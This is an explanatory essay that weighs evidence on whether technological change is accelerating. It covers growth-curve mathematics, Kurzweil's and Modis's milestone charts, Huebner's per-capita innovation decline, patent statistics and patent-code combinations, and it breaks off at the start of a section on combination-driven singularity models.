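# Is technological change accelerating? The evidence on the pace of invention, adoption and growth

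## What would it mean for technological change to accelerate?

Technological change is the invention of new tools and methods, the improvement of existing ones and their spread into general use. People have long believed that this process keeps getting faster. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", and futurists have since built theories on the idea. Some economists doubt it. Robert Gordon, who studies American growth, argues that many of the great inventions could happen only once, and that innovation may add less to growth in future than it did in the past.

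Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "accelerate" can mean several things and "technology" has no agreed unit of measurement.

Suppose a number measures the state of technology and rises every year. The weakest claim of acceleration is that it rises by more each year than the year before. A stronger claim is that its growth rate, the yearly increase as a share of the current level, stays constant. The strongest claim is that the growth rate itself keeps rising. People often confuse these claims. A savings account at a fixed 2% interest earns more money every year because the balance grows, but its interest rate stays the same.

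The philosopher David Thorstad also distinguishes absolute from relative acceleration in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of forecasts of runaway machine intelligence. Moving from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 are equal changes in relative terms, but the second is twice as large in absolute terms. Exponential growth therefore accelerates only in the absolute sense. According to The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil makes both of the stronger claims, that technology develops exponentially and that its rate of change also changes exponentially. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?*, an article from a Washington think tank, dismisses the phrase "accelerating exponentially" as "utter nonsense", which goes too far. Any exponential curve accelerates exponentially in absolute terms, since its yearly additions grow at the same rate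 as its level. Applied to the growth rate, the phrase is a much stronger claim, which could be true or false. The problem with the phrase is that a listener cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends.

### One equation

A single equation covers all the cases. The economist David Roodman uses it in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, taking it from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted it to world population in 1960:

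dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the quantity, t is time in years and dy/dt is the speed at which y is growing at a given moment. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The constant s scales this rate, and B is roughly the percentage by which the rate changes when y rises by 1%.

If B = -1, the speed is s, so y grows by the same amount every year and growth is linear. If B = 0, the growth rate is s whatever the size of y, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as y rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

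Epidemiologists use values of B between -1 and 0 to model the early weeks of an outbreak, as in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), where the exponent on the case count can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With B = -1/2, for example, y eventually grows like the square of time. Each year adds more than the last, but the percentage growth rate falls steadily, so the curve can accurately be described as either accelerating or slowing down.

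For any B other than 0, the solution is

y = (y₀^(-B) - s·B·t)^(-1/B)

where y₀ is the starting value. When B is positive, the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = y₀^(-B)/(s·B). At that date y is infinite.

For example, three curves that start at 100 will each initially grow at 2 units a year if s is 2 for the linear curve, 0.02 for the exponential one and 0.0002 for a hyperbolic one with B = 1.

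| Years elapsed | Linear (B = -1) | Exponential (B = 0) | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 25 | 150 | 165 | 200 |
| 40 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 50 | 200 | 272 | infinite |

Doubling times show how the three curves differ. The linear curve takes 50 years to go from 100 to 200 and another 100 years to reach 400. The exponential curve always doubles in about 35 years. The hyperbolic curve doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in a little over 6, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times in its first 50 years.

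No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop working before the date when it reaches infinity. A rising growth rate does not always imply such a date. Roodman points to a model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level. This produces "double exponential" growth, which speeds up without limit but stays finite at every date.

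Exponential growth can also be fast or slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years takes about twenty.

### Short records

After ten years, the three curves in the table are within about 4% of one another. Measurement error of that size would hide which curve produced the data, and few measures of technology are accurate to within a few per cent. By year 40, the curves are easy to tell apart. A forecast made by extending the best-fitting curve from only the first decade of data therefore depends mostly on the choice of formula.

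Longer records allow simple checks of whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, as Roodman explains in a plain-language companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Hyperbolic growth bends upward on that scale. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) sets out a test for hyperbolic growth with B = 1, which makes a straight line on a plot of reciprocals. In the example above, 1/y falls from 0.010 to 0.008 after ten years and 0.005 after twenty-five, and reaches zero at fifty. Both tests need good data over a wide range, which are usually missing.

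### S-curves

Most growth runs into a limit. The S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(-r(t-τ)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and τ is the date at which y reaches half of K. That date is the inflection point, where yearly additions stop rising and start to shrink. The growth rate is r·(1 - y/K), so it falls from the beginning, though at first by too little to notice. An S-curve is nearly exponential far below its ceiling, and the early part of an exponential is nearly linear, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) describes for models of population growth.

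A fourth curve in the example has the same start and initial speed but a ceiling of 400. After ten years it reaches 121, between the linear and exponential curves. After fifty it reaches 223 and is already past its inflection point, so its growth is slowing. Travel speed is a real example of growth that levelled off. By Gordon's figures, mass passenger travel went from about 5 km/h in the horse-drawn omnibus of 1860 to about 800 km/h in the Boeing 707 of 1958, doubling about every 13 years on average, but has not become faster since.

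A recent dispute about AI shows how hard it is to tell whether growth is approaching a ceiling. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems: the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes half the time. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading systems and estimated that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while they had fitted the horizon itself, which lets the few longest horizons dominate the error. They warned that the two fits were not directly comparable and that data alone could not rule out either shape.

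Results from the next few months went against the early bend. In March 2026 METR tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed the record up to May 2026 and criticised METR's estimates but did not overturn the exponential trend. A later ceiling remains possible, and a range that wide is consistent with more than one curve.

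A series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, can also look like a single exponential. The best-known possible example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013 and counted transistors per square millimetre. An exponential that doubled every 17 months at first and every 33 months later fitted poorly, and every chip after 1999 lay well above it. Six successive S-curves fitted better, even after a penalty for extra parameters. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three or more. The exact number of waves is less certain than the stop-and-go pattern, because six curves have eighteen adjustable parameters and the phases were identified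 from the same data.

A staircase like that follows an exponential as long as each step multiplies the level by the same factor and the steps come at even intervals, but neither condition is guaranteed. Ge and colleagues analysed a simple version in which a fixed number of S-curves, evenly spaced in time, multiply one another. The product climbs steeply until the last inflection point and then flattens. Along the way, its growth rate roughly tracks the number of technologies that have not yet reached their inflection points, so growth slows step by step unless inventors keep adding new technologies. Fitting curves to the existing steps can't show whether they will, because that depends on the inventors and the problems they face.

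### What to count

Measuring acceleration requires a quantity to track over time, and nobody has one for technology as a whole. Researchers can count new technologies as they appear, record how well an existing technology does its job, or track how quickly people adopt it. They can also look at the economic effect, usually through productivity, the output that an economy gets from each hour of work. These quantities need not move together. A decade could bring few inventions but rapid improvement of old ones, or many inventions that take thirty years to spread.

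Technological change is hard to measure by counting inventions, though that seems the most direct approach. Barkev Sanders, a patent researcher, complained in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity* (1962) that inventions had no commonly accepted unit. He cited an encyclopaedia's list of the seven greatest inventions, which put the control of fire and the invention of writing alongside tinned food. A simple count would give each of these equal weight.

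The economist Simon Kuznets (1962), in *Inventive Activity*, distinguished four ways to measure the size of an invention: the difficulty of the technical problem it solved, the further technical changes it made possible, the resources it required and its eventual contribution to the economy. The steam engine, unlike the safety match, opened the way to a series of later inventions. These measures can rank inventions differently. Kuznets suspected that the Bessemer converter solved a harder problem than the open-hearth furnace, yet the furnace became the basis of modern steelmaking. How to count inventions also depends on what is being measured. If two people independently invent the same device, a measure of inventive effort should count two inventions, while a measure of additions to knowledge should count one.

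ITIF describes faults in several of the substitutes. Prices affect measured productivity, so a surge in demand can look like technical progress. Energy use per person doesn't account for efficiency. Computing power is easy to measure but has little to do with much of the economy. Patents cover trivial devices as well as the microchip, and firms' readiness to file them changes over time. Unsurprisingly, the measures grow at different rates, with computing power growing exponentially while patents rise much more slowly.

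The choice of unit can also change the shape of the curve. Anything that grows exponentially grows linearly when measured by its logarithm, so growth rates are meaningful only if equal multiples represent comparable steps. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples do not represent comparable steps in the AI data. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is tenfold, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems.

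### Stocks, flows and shares

Even with an agreed unit, we have to choose between measuring a stock, such as all the patents an office has ever granted, and a flow, such as the patents it grants this year. A running total cannot fall. If inventors register 100 devices one year, 90 the next and 80 the year after, the total climbs from 100 to 190 to 270 even though invention is declining. If the yearly number rises by the same amount every year, the total follows the B = -1/2 curve, with ever larger additions and a falling growth rate. The stock and the flow grow at the same rate only when growth is exponential.

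Economic statistics can lead to the opposite mistake, because economists usually quote growth rates. An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 2% adds 2 units. When its output has reached 200 and it grows by only 1%, it still adds 2. A pessimist who says that the growth rate has halved and an optimist who says that the economy is adding as much as before are both correct.

Measuring change per person instead of in total can also reverse the conclusion. Until about 1800, Roodman notes, world output grew mainly because population did, so total output rose while living standards barely changed. In the United States, output per head has grown at a fairly steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. At that average pace per head, growth in total output would have fallen from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%. Similarly,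 if the number of researchers doubles and the number of inventions rises by 50%, inventions per researcher fall by a quarter.

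## Do lists of important inventions show acceleration?

The best-known evidence that technology is accelerating is a chart of milestones that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used it to support a theory from his 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*.

Kurzweil's law describes two feedback loops. People use the tools of one period to make the tools of the next, so each round of invention takes less time than the last. When a technology becomes profitable, people also put more money into improving it, which raises the growth rate. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects inventors to find a replacement each time, a change he calls a paradigm shift. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks sped up for the same reason.

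In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the cybernetician Francis Heylighen argues similarly that groups that do more with less outcompete others. The effort they save leaves more time for research, and better tools make it easier to test and share ideas. He extrapolates this process to a burst of near-infinite growth around 2040.

Feedback of this kind surely exists, but depending on its strength, it is compatible with almost any curve from linear to hyperbolic, so the feedback argument requires an estimate of that strength.

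Kurzweil's main claim is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He wrote in 2005 that the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first would bring about 20,000. Counting each decade at the pace it reaches at its end gives both figures. If the pace rises continuously instead, the figures are about 14 and 15,000 years. Either way, the twenty-first century would bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the pace by 1,024.

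### A chart with shrinking gaps

As evidence that change has behaved like this, Kurzweil plotted the major events of biological and technological history. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the years until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil concluded that a "Singularity" was coming, a period of change so fast that it would irreversibly transform human life. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

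A straight line on this chart implies more than exponential growth. The gap between events shrinks in proportion to the time left before some end date, so the rate of events is hyperbolic and becomes infinite on that date. By contrast, a rate that had always doubled every decade would have been about 10¹⁵ times slower in 1500 than in 2000. At the 1500 rate, the entire age of the universe would have produced only as much progress as a few minutes at the 2000 rate. Kurzweil avoids this absurd result by saying that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so doublings used to take longer.

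Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, fitted the hyperbola explicitly. For a list of milestones much like Kurzweil's, they found

events per year = 2.054 / (2029 - t)

where t is the calendar year. A second list gave an end date of 2027. They also proposed a mechanism. If new things arise from combinations of existing ones, and combinations with more ingredients succeed less often, the rate of new milestones grows exponentially with the number already reached. That produces the hyperbola. But the infinity appears only when they treat milestones as a smooth flow. When they calculate in separate steps, growth is explosive but finite at every date, and they warn against using their fitted values for long-range prediction.

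The formula is already hard to defend as a forecast. It implies between four and five milestones from 2000 to the start of 2026, each comparable to the invention of agriculture or the industrial revolution, and few historians would find that many.

### Why the points line up

Part of the straightness comes from the axes. Every event on the chart has already happened, so the gap between one event and the next can't exceed the first event's age, and no point can rise above the diagonal. Points sit just below it whenever each event is roughly half as old as the one before. Because each axis covers about ten powers of ten, points also look close to the diagonal when the gaps vary widely. A gap equal to a tenth of an event's age is plotted less than one power of ten below a gap equal to nine tenths of it.

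*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, lists fourteen milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to artificial intelligence, which he dates to 2023. For each of the first eleven, the gap to the next milestone is between 44% and 75% of the milestone's age in 2000, so the milestones seem to come faster and faster as 2000 approaches. But if we stop the list at the industrial revolution and measure ages from 1800, the first eight gaps are between 47% and 76% of the milestones' ages, so someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have seen the same acceleration toward their own time.

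The axes explain only part of the pattern. Events spaced evenly, such as one every hundred million years, would make a flat line, so the listed events do bunch towards the present. The bunching could come from history or from how the compilers chose events.

People who compile these lists know the recent past in much more detail. Wood, hide and plant fibre rot, so most early inventions left no trace, and archaeologists can date the survivors only roughly. Kurzweil gives the computer and the personal computer a point each, while writing and the wheel share one. His biological events have a subtler bias. They include the origins of the primates, the apes, the human family, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*, and each of these groups contains the next. Anyone who traces the ancestry of a living species, even a beetle, through ever smaller groups will find that the gaps between events get shorter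 towards the present.

The choice of what counts as one event matters as much. Modis puts nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the transistor into a single milestone. Splitting them would make change in the twentieth century look faster. He admits the choice is subjective and says he checked it against the opinions of Nobel laureates and other reputable sources.

Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that the line depended on his own choice of events. He argued that it did not, because he got the same result from fifteen lists, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Modis had merged thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which gave the same line. This agreement is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the compilers, who looked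 back from about the same date. The fifteen lists are also not fully independent, because two of them are Modis's own.

### A peak instead of a countdown

Modis rejects Kurzweil's conclusion, although Kurzweil used his milestones. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a response to Kurzweil's book, Modis recalled that he thought he had discovered the subject, then found that a "cult" had grown up around it, from which he kept his distance.

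Modis proposes instead that the rate of change follows a bell curve and is now near the top. He assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He plotted these values in sequence and fitted a bell curve, the slope of an S-curve. The curve peaks between the internet (milestone 13) and AI (milestone 14). It gives a gap of about 27 years after AI, so he expects the next cluster of milestones, perhaps in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, around 2050, and expects it to add less complexity than AI did.

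The evidence for a peak rests on very few observations. The last five gaps in the list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and they suggest slowing only because the fourth is no shorter than the third and the fifth is only somewhat shorter. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would have been 17 years and the sign of a peak much weaker. The fit has an R² of 0.98, meaning that the curve accounts for 98% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the values for the first nine gaps are all close to zero on his scale, so the last four almost entirely determine the fit.

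His forecasts have also shifted. In 2002 he predicted that change would soon stop accelerating. In a twenty-year update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His own curve put the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster including AI and robotics. He has since moved AI to a 2023 milestone that also includes social media, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2010. The exponential trend failed his test partly because he decided which years had milestones.

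Modis gives two further reasons to expect a slowdown. He thinks societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with car deaths and AIDS. He also points out that the world's yearly population increase peaked in 1997 on his fitted curve, about 25 years before his peak in complexity. That gap is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing, though he says the match does not prove causation.

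### Inventions per person

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) drew the most pessimistic conclusion from a list, and population is central to its method. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre in California, did the study independently. To avoid relying on only a few dozen milestones, he used *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 events. He counted the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages year by year from 1453 to 2003 and divided the counts by world population.

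Huebner wanted to know whether technology has a limit. He meant an economic limit, which he expected people to reach before any physical one: engineers could dig a canal across the continental United States, but it would never be worth the cost. Without a limit, he reasoned, each person should become ever more inventive, since there is more technology to build on. With one, inventions per person should rise, peak about halfway to the limit and then decline. He therefore fitted a bell curve, adjusted so that a growing population makes it taller and narrower:

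r = k₁·P^k₂ · exp(-k₃·[P^k₂·(t - μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, t is the year, and k₁, k₂, k₃ and μ are constants he estimated from the data. The curve peaks in 1873. He projected that in 2024 it would fall below three events per billion, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

Huebner multiplied r by population and summed the result over time to get the level of technology. He called the total over all time, past and future, the economic limit. He estimated that the world had reached 85% of it by 2004, and projected 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038. These percentages assume that the curve will keep falling as fitted. A bell curve always has a finite area, so fitting one produces a limit whether or not a limit exists.

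The 1873 peak also depends on dividing by population. Huebner said plainly that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population had grown proportionally more. Multiplying his formula back by population gives approximate raw numbers:

| Year | World population (billions) | Events per billion people per year | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
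| 1900 | 1.6 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 (projected) | 7.9 | 3 | 23 |

On the fitted curve, the yearly number of events almost doubled in the century after the supposed peak. Even the curve's decline after 1980 may come from its bell shape rather than from the listed events. Adler (2005), in the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation*, gave the rate at the time as seven events per billion people per year, or about 45 a year in total.

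But the raw numbers don't support Kurzweil's claim that the rate doubles every decade. They grew by about 0.6% a year from 1873 to 1980, whereas doubling every decade would have multiplied them more than a thousandfold.

Huebner chose events per person because they measure how inventive the average person is. But one person's invention can serve everybody, so the total number of events is the better guide to how fast the world's technology is changing. World population is also a poor stand-in for the number of people trying to invent things. Huebner acknowledged that much of the population lived in poor countries that contributed little to new technology, and as a check he counted US patents per US resident, which peaked in 1916. He defended dividing by population as the cautious choice, since dividing by world output per head would have made the decline 2.55 times steeper over the twentieth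 century.

### The replies to Huebner

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list of about 7,000 events was arbitrary and that arbitrary measures give meaningless results. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as well to a chart of a few dozen milestones. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, said it would be better to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing, some of which had grown exponentially while others had not.

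John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted the decline in the data but thought it was partly an illusion. He argued that more and more progress happens inside products, where chroniclers don't see it. The journalist Ronald Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005) gives the example of a Model T and a Toyota Prius, which are both cars but have very different technologies under their hoods. Huebner replied that anything chroniclers of technology fail to notice is probably minor.

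His answer is too quick, because a thousand small improvements to engines or chips can matter more than one famous invention. But chroniclers overcount the recent past. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and Huebner pointed out that removing such repeats would make the decline he found steeper. Nobody has measured whether this bias is larger than the one from leaving out small improvements.

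Huebner's list has some support from a separate inventory of achievements in the arts and sciences, Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that in 2012 a researcher named Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and Murray's figures. The decline is therefore probably not peculiar to one book. Murray's inventory stops at 1950, though, so it cannot confirm the steepest part of the fall.

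Modis took a position between the two camps. He agreed with Huebner that exponential change could not last, but expected a long, slow decline, with as much change still to come as had already occurred.

Huebner's forecast for 2018 and 2024 is hard to test directly, because someone would have to extend the list using the same standard of importance. He also said he did not intend to predict exact dates. The indirect evidence is mostly against him. Computerworld, citing a Brookings Institution study, reported that US patents had recovered to about 387 per million people by 2011, compared with 410 in 1916. Huebner's explanation for the decline was that inventors had already found most of the "major branches" of technology and were filling in the smaller ones. But Modis, who does not believe in runaway growth, now counts AI as a milestone on a par with the industrial revolution. He dates it to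 2023, a year before Huebner's curve was due to reach its medieval level. Huebner had named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

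## Do patents show more new technologies each year?

Patents avoid one weakness of event lists, because nobody has to decide afterwards which inventions were important. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited number of years. In exchange, the inventor publishes a description, which the patent office keeps. The United States has granted patents since 1790, and Kurzweil included a chart of them, *U.S. Patents Granted*, in *The Singularity Is Near*.

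The growth rate of patents has changed several times, so the record is not a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted 458 patents in 1840, 12,157 in 1870, 43,892 in 1916 and 61,819 in 1980, according to its table *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008). Growth therefore slowed from about 11% a year to 2.8% and then to 0.5%. After 1980 it recovered to about 4.6% a year, until grants peaked at roughly 355,000 in 2019. *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*, from the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, counts 323,272 grants in 2025, 9% below the peak. *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) gives a slightly higher count of about 325,800 and describes a plateau since 2021.

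The growth rate rose after 1980, as the stronger claims of acceleration require, but it never returned to its pre-1870 level and has been slightly negative since 2019.

Patent applications are still rising worldwide. WIPO (2026), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted a record 3.9 million in 2025, or about 475 per million people. That was 6% more than in 2024 and the fastest growth in nearly a decade. Most of the growth comes from China. Applicants there filed 1.9 million of the 2025 total, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). In 2024, China supplied at least 153,072 of the roughly 170,000 additional applications worldwide, according to the WIPO figures in IIPLA's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* (2025).

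Applications through the international route, which inventors use to seek protection in several countries, have grown by an average of only 0.1% a year since 2020. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) reports about 275,900 in 2025. If the millions of extra national applications described inventions of worldwide value, more of their owners would presumably have sought protection abroad.

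### Patents per head

Huebner's check on his event list, US patents per head, peaked in 1916. The same calculation, which counts only patents granted to US residents, gives these results with the office's own figures and census estimates of population:

| Year | Patents to US residents | US population (millions) | Patents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885 | 22,506 | 57 | 397 |
| 1916 | 41,884 | 102 | 411 |
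| 1932 | 49,072 | 125 | 393 |
| 1979 | 32,646 | 225 | 145 |
| 2001 | 98,317 | 285 | 345 |
| 2013 | 133,593 | 316 | 423 |
| 2019 | 167,115 | 328 | 509 |

The last two rows come from *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. They cover only inventions, while the earlier rows also include patents for ornamental designs and new plants, so the table slightly understates the recovery.

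Huebner was right that patents per head peaked in 1916 in the data he had, which ended in 2001, though that peak was only a small bump on a plateau that lasted from the 1880s to the early 1930s. He thought the series fitted a bell curve better than an exponential. But it had started rising again in the 1990s, as he noted, and by 2013 it had passed the old peak, which doesn't fit a bell curve. John Smart, who had criticised Huebner's event list, argued in 2005 that patents per head were already back to 95% of their peak, according to the magazine Reason (2005), but on Huebner's definition the figure was about 84%.

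The rate may since have dropped back to its level of a century ago. IFI CLAIMS counts 136,131 grants to US companies in 2025, or about 400 per million people. It assigns patents by company, while FRED assigns them by where the first-named inventor lives, so some of the drop since 2019 could come from this difference in method. But grants to US companies also fell within IFI CLAIMS's own consistent count, by 4% in 2024 and more than 5% in 2025.

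### What else moves the count

These swings don't necessarily reflect changes in inventiveness. Countries, industries and firms differ in how readily they patent what they invent, and the same country can change over time. In 2025, applicants in South Korea filed about 6,200 applications per million people and applicants in the United States about 1,400, but few people would conclude that Koreans are more than four times as inventive.

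Changes in the law can raise or lower patent counts even when the pace of invention stays the same. Until July 1836, the US patent office issued patents without checking that the inventions were new. A new law then required examiners to check, and grants fell from 752 in 1835 to 436 in 1837. US applications rose 12% in 1995 and fell 8% in 1996 because applicants hurried to file before a change in the length of protection took effect in June 1995.

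The legal change that matters most for the question of acceleration came in 1982, when Congress moved all patent appeals to a single court, the Federal Circuit. US applications had stayed near 100,000 a year since 1969, but they more than quadrupled between 1983 and 2007. *Uspto utility patents 10 million issued*, a 2018 article in The Verge, gives the usual explanation, which is that the new court caused the growth. Many lawyers regard the court as friendlier to patent owners, which made patents more valuable. Personal computers and genetic engineering also took off in those years, and the totals alone can't separate their effect from the court's.

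Patent counts also depend on fees. When Britain cut its initial fee from £25 to £4 in the 1880s, applications more than doubled within a year, though British inventiveness is unlikely to have done so.

Firms also change their patenting strategies. IBM received more than 8,600 US patents in 2021 and just under 2,200 in 2025. According to IFI CLAIMS, the company chose to stop pursuing the largest number of grants and concentrate on a few areas such as cloud computing and AI. IBM's decline equals about a fifth of the total fall in US grants since 2019. Other firms now keep fast-moving technology secret instead of patenting it, so a field can advance quickly while its patent count falls.

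Finally, an office can only grant patents as fast as its examiners work. Between 1971 and 1979 US grants fell by 38% while applications fell by only 4%, so most of the 1979 low in the table above reflects slower processing by the office rather than fewer applications from inventors. Slow examination may also explain part of the current plateau. IFI CLAIMS puts the number of unexamined applications at 540,000 in 2018, and USPTO (2026) reports that it reached a high of 837,928 in January 2025 and was 776,995 in April 2026.

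Patent applications are a more current guide than grants, although they include some that the office will reject. *Global Trends in Patenting*, a report from the US National Science Foundation, puts the average wait from application to grant at two to four years. Squires (2026), the director of the US patent office, told Congress that it received about 475,233 new applications in the 2025 fiscal year, 2% more than the year before, but IFI CLAIMS gives 393,344 for calendar 2025, a fall of 9%. The counts probably differ because IFI CLAIMS counts applications when the office publishes them, usually eighteen months after filing.

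### Technology codes

A count of patents also treats a new kind of engine and a slightly better hinge as equal. One way round this is to look at the technologies each patent uses. When examiners accept a patent, they label it with technology codes, each standing for a distinct technical function. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used these codes to analyse US patents from 1790 to 2010. The system had about 161,000 codes in 474 broad classes.

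They distinguished three running totals: patents, codes and combinations of codes. Their example has five patents. In the first year, patent 1 carries code A and patent 2 carries codes A and B. In the second year, patent 3 carries A and B, patent 4 carries C, D and E, and patent 5 carries only E.

After the first year there are two patents, two codes (A and B) and two combinations (A alone, and A with B). The second year adds three patents and three codes but only two combinations, because patent 3 repeats patent 2's pair. That makes five patents, five codes and four combinations in total. Patent 5 adds a new combination even though its only code first appeared in patent 4.

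In the patent record, the total numbers of patents, technology codes and combinations of codes grew together exponentially until about 1870. After that, patents and combinations kept growing in step, while new codes became rare. Patents already covered about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and only about 11,000 more appeared over the next century and more, while the number of patents rose from under a million to nearly eight million.

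For two centuries, the share of patents that combined technologies in a new way hardly changed from about 60%, while the other 40% reused an earlier combination. Youn and colleagues concluded that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. They do not expect combinations to run out. The 161,000 technology codes allow almost 13 billion possible pairs, before counting larger groups, though most would be useless.

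This evidence suggests that patents do not show more new technologies each year. Inventors produce more patents and more combinations each year, but hardly any new building blocks. But this evidence relies on codes that examiners write to help people search old patents, not to record history.

When examiners create a code, they also add it to every earlier patent that fits. A code created in the 1980s can therefore be added to a patent from the 1880s, and the analysis then dates that technology to the 1880s. This is correct if the old patent really contained the same technology. But examiners have had more than a century to add codes to an early patent, and they may not yet have created separate codes for what is new in a recent one. This bias toward older technology is the opposite of the one in milestone lists, whose compilers know the recent past best.

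Part of the early growth also comes from starting with an empty record, in which even an old technology counts as new the first time it is patented. Youn and colleagues give a similar explanation for the first decades of the nineteenth century, when inventors rushed to patent technologies that already existed.

New codes can appear for old technologies. IFI CLAIMS reports that H10D, a code for transistors, diodes and chips, entered its list of the twenty most common codes in 2025, although engineers have made these devices for decades. In the same year, the older semiconductor code H01L declined more than any other. These figures use a newer classification than the one Youn and colleagues used, but they show how much a count of codes depends on how examiners classify patents.

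These problems could greatly exaggerate the slowdown. It is hard to believe that the century of antibiotics, nuclear reactors and computers added only about 7% to the stock of technical functions. More likely, many codes describe functions so general that modern inventions fit under nineteenth-century labels. A fair test would take the lists of codes in use in, say, 1900, 1950 and 2000, and count how many codes examiners added between those dates.

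The 60% figure depends partly on how many codes examiners attach to each patent, because a larger set of codes is more likely to be unique, whatever the invention. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12% by 2010. New combinations may also have become narrower. Among patents with several codes, the share that took them all from one broad class fell from about half before 1930 to about 30% after the Second World War, then climbed back to about half during the surge in patenting. Because the 60% share is constant, the yearly number of new combinations can speed up only when the number of patents does, so law, fees and strategy distort it in the same way.

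### From combination to infinity

If inventors mostly combine old inventions, a growing stock of inventions should make new ones easier to find. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, worked out when this feedback would lead to an explosion. Their basic model is

dN/dt = μN^(1+z)

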